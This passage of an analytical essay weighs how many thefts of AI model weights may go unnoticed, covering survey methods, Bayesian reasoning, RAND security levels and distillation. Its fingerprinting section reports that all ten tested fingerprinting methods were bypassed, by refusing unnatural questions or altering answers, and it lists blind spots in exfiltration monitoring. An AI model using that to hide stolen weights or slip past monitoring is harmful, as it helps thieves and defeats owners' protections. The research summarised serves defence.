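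They also checked their results against a survey by Statistics Netherlands. They estimated that a large company had a 1.3% chance of being attacked in a given year, while the survey's figures were 4.0% for 2021 and 2.3% for 2022. The match is loose, though they described the two as closely aligned. The researchers suggest that the survey may include failed attacks and companies that suffered only because a supplier or partner was hit.

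### Thefts that no list can contain

Capture–recapture suits ransomware because nearly every victim knows about the attack, so each attack has some chance of being reported to the police, handled by a recovery firm or listed on a gang's website.

A theft that the victim never notices may have no chance of reaching any list. If there were 1,000 such thefts on top of the 150 in the example, the court records would still contain 60 cases and the investigators' records 50, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 150. Capture–recapture estimates only the number of thefts that could have appeared on the lists.

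For this reason, the method fails for covert theft by states. Company announcements, lawsuits, indictments and investigators' reports nearly always begin with somebody noticing an intrusion. Adding more lists of this kind wouldn't help, because a theft that nobody noticed would be missing from all of them. The extra lists might even make the record falsely look almost complete, since the thefts that people did notice would appear on several of them.

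Model weights are an extreme case. Two journalists who independently compiled lists of stolen models might both list the same four public leaks. The formula would then estimate a total of four thefts (4 × 4 ÷ 4), with none hidden, even if foreign intelligence services had copies of every leading model.

### Asking the victims

Surveys can reach victims who noticed a theft and told nobody. They are also among the better sources on cybercrime, though most sources are poor. In *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They warn that security vendors may publish inflated figures for publicity and that the estimates define cybercrime differently.

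For their own estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a survey of British businesses and another of American individuals, then added spending on security. They arrived at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They preferred surveys because victims report their losses directly, including losses they never reported to the authorities.

Lukosiute and colleagues left out the value of stolen intellectual property because they decided that estimates of it were too subjective. Yet this loss matters most when someone takes source code or weights. Even a company that discovers such a theft may not know for a long time what the thief took, how the thief might use it or what it will cost.

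A few extreme answers can also distort a survey. In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley considered a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Florêncio and Herley found that a handful of answers dominated most of the surveys they examined, and that in some cases one or two people accounted for most of the estimated loss.

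A survey that counted thefts instead of dollars would limit the effect of any one answer, but mistaken answers would still matter if thefts were rare. Suppose one company in 1,000 has noticed a theft of its source code and says so, and 1% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they are thinking of a stolen laptop. The survey would then count about 11 victims per 1,000 companies instead of one.

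A business survey usually relies on one person to answer for the whole company, and that person may not know the answer either. Meurs and colleagues cite a study in which 30.8% of victimised companies answered "don't know" or gave no answer. If a company has told only its executives and a few security staff about a theft, whoever fills in the questionnaire could truthfully say they have never heard of one.

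Researchers can make it safer to admit a theft. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which uses chance to hide each person's true answer. In a common version, respondents toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal the true answer. If 5% of 1,000 companies knew that they had lost code, about 525 would say yes: 500 because of the coin and 25 because it was true. The researchers would subtract the 500 and double the remainder, which gives 50 companies, or 5%. This method makes the estimate less precise, since chance alone could move it by about six percentage points in either direction. With a dozen AI laboratories, the result would be almost meaningless.

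Surveys could improve estimates of how often companies disclose the thefts they know about, which is one of the steps that make up q, the chance that a private theft becomes known. They can't measure how often companies notice thefts, because a victim can't report a theft it never noticed, however well the survey protects its answers.

### Recognising a stolen model

An owner who did not notice that a model was stolen might still recognise a copy by its fingerprint. A fingerprint is a feature, either found in the model or added to it, that identifies the model and its modified versions.

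The owner can, for example, train the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to a suspect model. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each answer, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching on three independent questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 secret questions and answers to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without noticeably reducing its abilities. A large supply is useful because asking a question reveals it.

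A determined thief can defeat these marks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), which Nasery wrote with another group, tested ten recent fingerprinting methods against someone who runs the stolen model and wants to hide its origin. The researchers bypassed all ten while keeping the model useful. For instance, whoever runs a model can refuse questions that look unnatural or alter its answers before users see them. A missing fingerprint therefore doesn't show that a model is legitimate.

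Comparing the models' weights works better. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their tests still worked after one model had been trained much further. But the tests require the weights of both models, and a thief has no reason to share theirs.

Outsiders who can only query a model can compare its answers statistically with those of a known model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. A test this sensitive could fail to recognise a stolen model that the thief had compressed or retrained. Similar answers don't prove that weights were copied either, because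 a model distilled from Claude can also answer like Claude. This may be why Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude.

All of these tests require some access to the suspect model. Mistral could examine Miqu because anyone could download it, and an owner could query a stolen model that a rival sold as an online service. But if an intelligence service ran the model on its own computers for its own analysts, the owner could not test it. Better fingerprints would therefore mostly expose public releases and commercial use. In the release-ratio formula, that could raise p without changing q for covert thefts by states.

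## What the scarcity of known weight thefts shows

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. Alexandra Alper's Reuters report on the letters said that few thefts of weights by such actors had come to light.

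The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have answered publicly since. Khanna was still criticising the industry in early December, when he told a hearing that "AI companies will not regulate themselves", according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had sent harder questions to nine companies in April. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter. The senators asked whether each company believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers, how many people had access to the weights, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. The only court case they cited was that of Linwei Ding, who took files about chips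 and software, not weights. A judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions.

Officials have made stronger accusations, but not clearly about weights. In July, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of "covertly copying" Anthropic's most advanced model. AFP's headline called this stealing (*White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The detailed accounts that American agencies and companies have since given describe distillation. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI said the people behind the campaign it partly blamed on Moonshot had not compromised a database. A November report on Chinese AI from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex. People without access can't know whether the annex mentions stolen weights, so its existence is not evidence either way.

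The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 NovelAI break-in unless it refers only to leading models. There is still no publicly confirmed case of a thief taking a leading model's weights and keeping them private.

### How much the silence is worth

Suppose n private thefts have happened, each with an independent probability q of becoming publicly known. The chance that all of them are still unknown is (1 − q)ⁿ. For five thefts, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if q is 0.1, and 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, if q is 0.8. A lack of known thefts is therefore strong evidence against five having happened only if each was likely to become public.

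Suppose, for simplicity, that two readers both believe there have been either five such thefts or none. One puts the chance of five at 10%, and the other puts it at 80%. The table shows what each should believe after accounting for the absence of reported thefts.

| q | Chance that five thefts all stay unknown | Doubter (10% before) | Suspecter (80% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 9% | 78% |
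| 0.1 | 59% | 6% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The suspecter multiplies the 0.8 chance of five thefts by the 59% chance of silence after them, which gives 0.47. The chance of no thefts is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 because silence is then certain. The two add up to 0.67, and 0.47 is 70% of that.

Much of the argument about hidden thefts is about the value of q. If q is low, the lack of known thefts barely changes either reader's estimate, and they go on disagreeing. If q is high, both should conclude that five thefts almost certainly didn't happen.

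A lack of known thefts is stronger evidence against a long series of thefts than against a single one. If each theft has a 10% chance of becoming known (q = 0.1), one theft would stay unknown 90% of the time, but 20 thefts would all stay unknown only 12% of the time.

Nobody knows q, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose a reader thinks q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.8. The chance that five thefts all stay unknown is then 45%, found by calculating the chance for each value of q and averaging the two results. Plugging the average q of 0.41 into the formula instead gives 7%, which is too low.

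The absence of known thefts in late 2026 is also weaker evidence against hidden thefts than the same absence would be in 2036, because a theft can take years to come to light. If each hidden theft had a 10% chance of coming to light each year, the probability that five thefts would all stay unknown would be 59% after one year but only 0.5% after ten. It has been only a few years since leading laboratories first held weights that a foreign state would badly want, and American charges against hackers in China have sometimes appeared more than a decade after the first intrusion.

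The absence of known cases is much more informative for thefts that end in public release. If p, the chance that a public release becomes known, is 0.95, the chance that five releases would all go unnoticed is about three in ten million. It's fairly safe to conclude that criminals and activists haven't been posting the weights of leading closed models.

### Two readings of the same record

One view is that theft is rare because laboratories guard their weights closely, a transfer of several terabytes would set off alarms, and a rival with a stolen model would expose the theft by releasing something suspiciously good. Another is that capable states have probably succeeded, because they want the weights, have the means to take them, and would leave no public trace. Zuckerberg relies on this second view when he cites espionage in arguing for publishing models.

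### Can laboratories keep a state out?

The most detailed public analysis of who could steal weights is a 2024 study for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, with amateurs at the bottom and criminal gangs and disloyal employees in the middle. The fourth class covers states' ordinary operations, and the fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the matching class.

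The researchers listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the lower three classes but feasible for states. A company could therefore protect itself well against criminals and still be open to attacks that only a state would attempt.

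RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching the top security level was "currently not possible". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said in a talk that year that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights.

Companies have improved their defences since, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level two or reaching level three, with a few perhaps starting on level four, but acknowledged that no company had stated its level publicly. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, not states. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, deals mainly with measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as new buildings and hardware purchases, so probably no company has full top-level protection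 yet.

The claim that laboratories guard their weights against criminals is thus believable, and the absence of public leaks supports it. The same claim about a determined state is much weaker, though RAND's experts disagreed most about the top attackers. Some thought level three would be enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

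### Would anyone notice the transfer?

The size of the weights helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a server running a language model does predictable work and sends out mostly text, so unusual traffic should stand out. But customers make a huge number of legitimate requests every day, and a thief can try to hide among them.

The paper also excludes thieves who use a developer's laptop or steal the machine that holds the weights. Watching the server's outgoing traffic would not catch either kind of thief, and it would not protect a forgotten copy on a less secure system, which is one of the weak points on RAND's list.

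RAND's experts argued heatedly over limiting how much data can leave a server. Some called it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. RAND placed limits built into the hardware at level four, above the level where the FAR.AI speaker put most laboratories. A laboratory can notice a large transfer only if someone has set up a way to detect it, and no public source shows how many laboratories have done so.

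### Would a rival's model give the theft away?

A company with a stolen copy of the best American model could match it immediately. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. That gap is decent evidence that no Chinese company has been openly selling a stolen copy of a current American model.

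The scarcity of known weight thefts is weak evidence against less visible uses of stolen models. A company could use a stolen model privately to produce training data and release only its own model, which would still lag behind the stolen one. An intelligence service could use a stolen model to look for flaws in software or study weaknesses in the original, without giving any company a copy.

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a gap of only six months might suggest theft. There are more ordinary explanations. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips, and no single model uses all of a country's computing power.

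Know-how spreads as well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer six and a half months behind could match the leader's earlier result with about 57% of the computing power, provided it had learned or rediscovered the same techniques. That would help, but it wouldn't make up for a sixteenfold gap. An engineer can pass on a technique in conversation, without copying a large file that someone might notice, so even a rival that did steal something may not have needed the weights.

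Distillation is another explanation, and the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. But together with talent, efficient engineering and borrowed techniques, it can explain the results so far without stolen weights.

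The distillation is weak evidence that the accused companies don't have the weights. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds a little to that evidence. It reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic made Claude harder to distil. A stolen copy of Claude would have let them ignore the new restrictions. The article relies largely on anonymous sources and concerns only those two companies.

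Rival models are therefore poor evidence for either side. They would expose a careless commercial thief, but they look much the same whether or not an intelligence service has a copy of the weights.

### From "could" to "probably did"

States clearly want access to AI companies. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), state-backed groups are trying to recruit insiders and to place people in remote jobs under false pretences. This isn't yet evidence that they are trying to steal weights, because some people who get jobs this way are after a salary, and an insider might be asked for research plans or chip designs instead.

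The claim that a successful state theft would stay hidden has better support. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If "vast majority" means at least 90%, at most one in ten of those attacks became public, and counting attacks that nobody noticed would lower the share further. The experts were describing attacks on all kinds of targets, and they knew only what they had learned through their own work, so this figure can't be used directly as q for stolen weights. But it does make values like 0.5 or 0.8 hard to defend for thefts by leading states.

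The probability that a state has stolen the weights depends on how often states try and how often they succeed, not only on whether they want the weights, can take them and can hide the theft. Suppose that each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success. One attempt would probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. No public source gives the number of attempts, which Khanna asked for.

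RAND's feasibility scores can't fill this gap, because each score estimates only whether a single operation could carry out a particular method against an average technology company with basic security. The method counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each class. If a theft needed four steps and each had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the whole operation would succeed only 41% of the time, and less often against a better-defended laboratory.

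States also have other uses for their best hackers. RAND noted that even the most advanced states rarely mount top-priority operations. Using a secret software flaw risks exposing it, and a stolen model may be out of date within a year. A government that can distil American models, or wait six months for its own companies to catch up, might put its effort elsewhere. But neither alternative would work for a government that wants to find weaknesses in the exact model its adversary uses.

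Expert forecasts could help, but they're scarce. The best-known one, *AI 2027*, is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which China steals the weights of a leading American model in early 2027. It describes a single imagined sequence of events and doesn't estimate how often thieves succeed. RAND's scores come from experts, but they aren't forecasts either. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends RAND's method to research techniques but doesn't estimate how often anyone steals them.

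Limited visibility would also affect a forecasting question about weight theft. The question needs an outcome that somebody can check, usually through a news report or an official statement. If five thefts happened in a year and each had a 2% chance of becoming known that year, the question would resolve as "yes" only about 10% of the time, so even a forecaster who was sure that all five would happen should answer about 10%.

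### What should change each side's mind

A lack of known thefts can't make it more likely that thefts happened. It is certain if there were no thefts and less than certain if there were, so it lowers the probability of theft or, if q (the chance that any given theft becomes known) is zero, leaves it unchanged. It can, however, raise the probability that any thefts that did happen were well hidden. People who suspect hidden thefts sometimes notice only this second effect and treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how good the thieves are. If someone starts out 80% sure that five thefts happened and thinks q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.8, hearing of no thefts should lower the 80% to 64%, while the chance that q is low, given that the thefts happened, rises from 50% to almost 100%.

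Anyone who suspects that model weights have been stolen without public knowledge should be able to name findings that would count against that suspicion. If a laboratory ran many unannounced attempts to steal its own weights, using testers as skilled as a state's, and its staff caught nearly all of them, a successful theft from that laboratory would seem less likely. Leaked internal records from a capable agency would also count against the suspicion if they listed its AI targets and results but no stolen weights. If someone would dismiss the tests as too easy and the records as planted, whatever their quality, no evidence could change their view.

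Doubters should likewise become less confident if testers repeatedly reached the weights unnoticed, if a defector described a stolen model in convincing detail, or if investigators found a closed model's weights on a foreign agency's server. A doubter who dismisses every case without a public confession from the thief has also made their belief untestable.

The answers to Khanna's letters could change minds on both sides, depending on how far intruders got before the companies caught them. Thirty attempts that all failed at the login page would suggest that the outer defences work, at least against those attackers. Three attempts that staff noticed only after copying had begun would be more worrying, because a slightly better thief might have finished. A report of no attempts would be the hardest to interpret. The senators wrote in April that Chinese hackers should be "highly motivated" to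 get the weights, and if they're right, a company that has never seen an attempt may not be looking in the right places.
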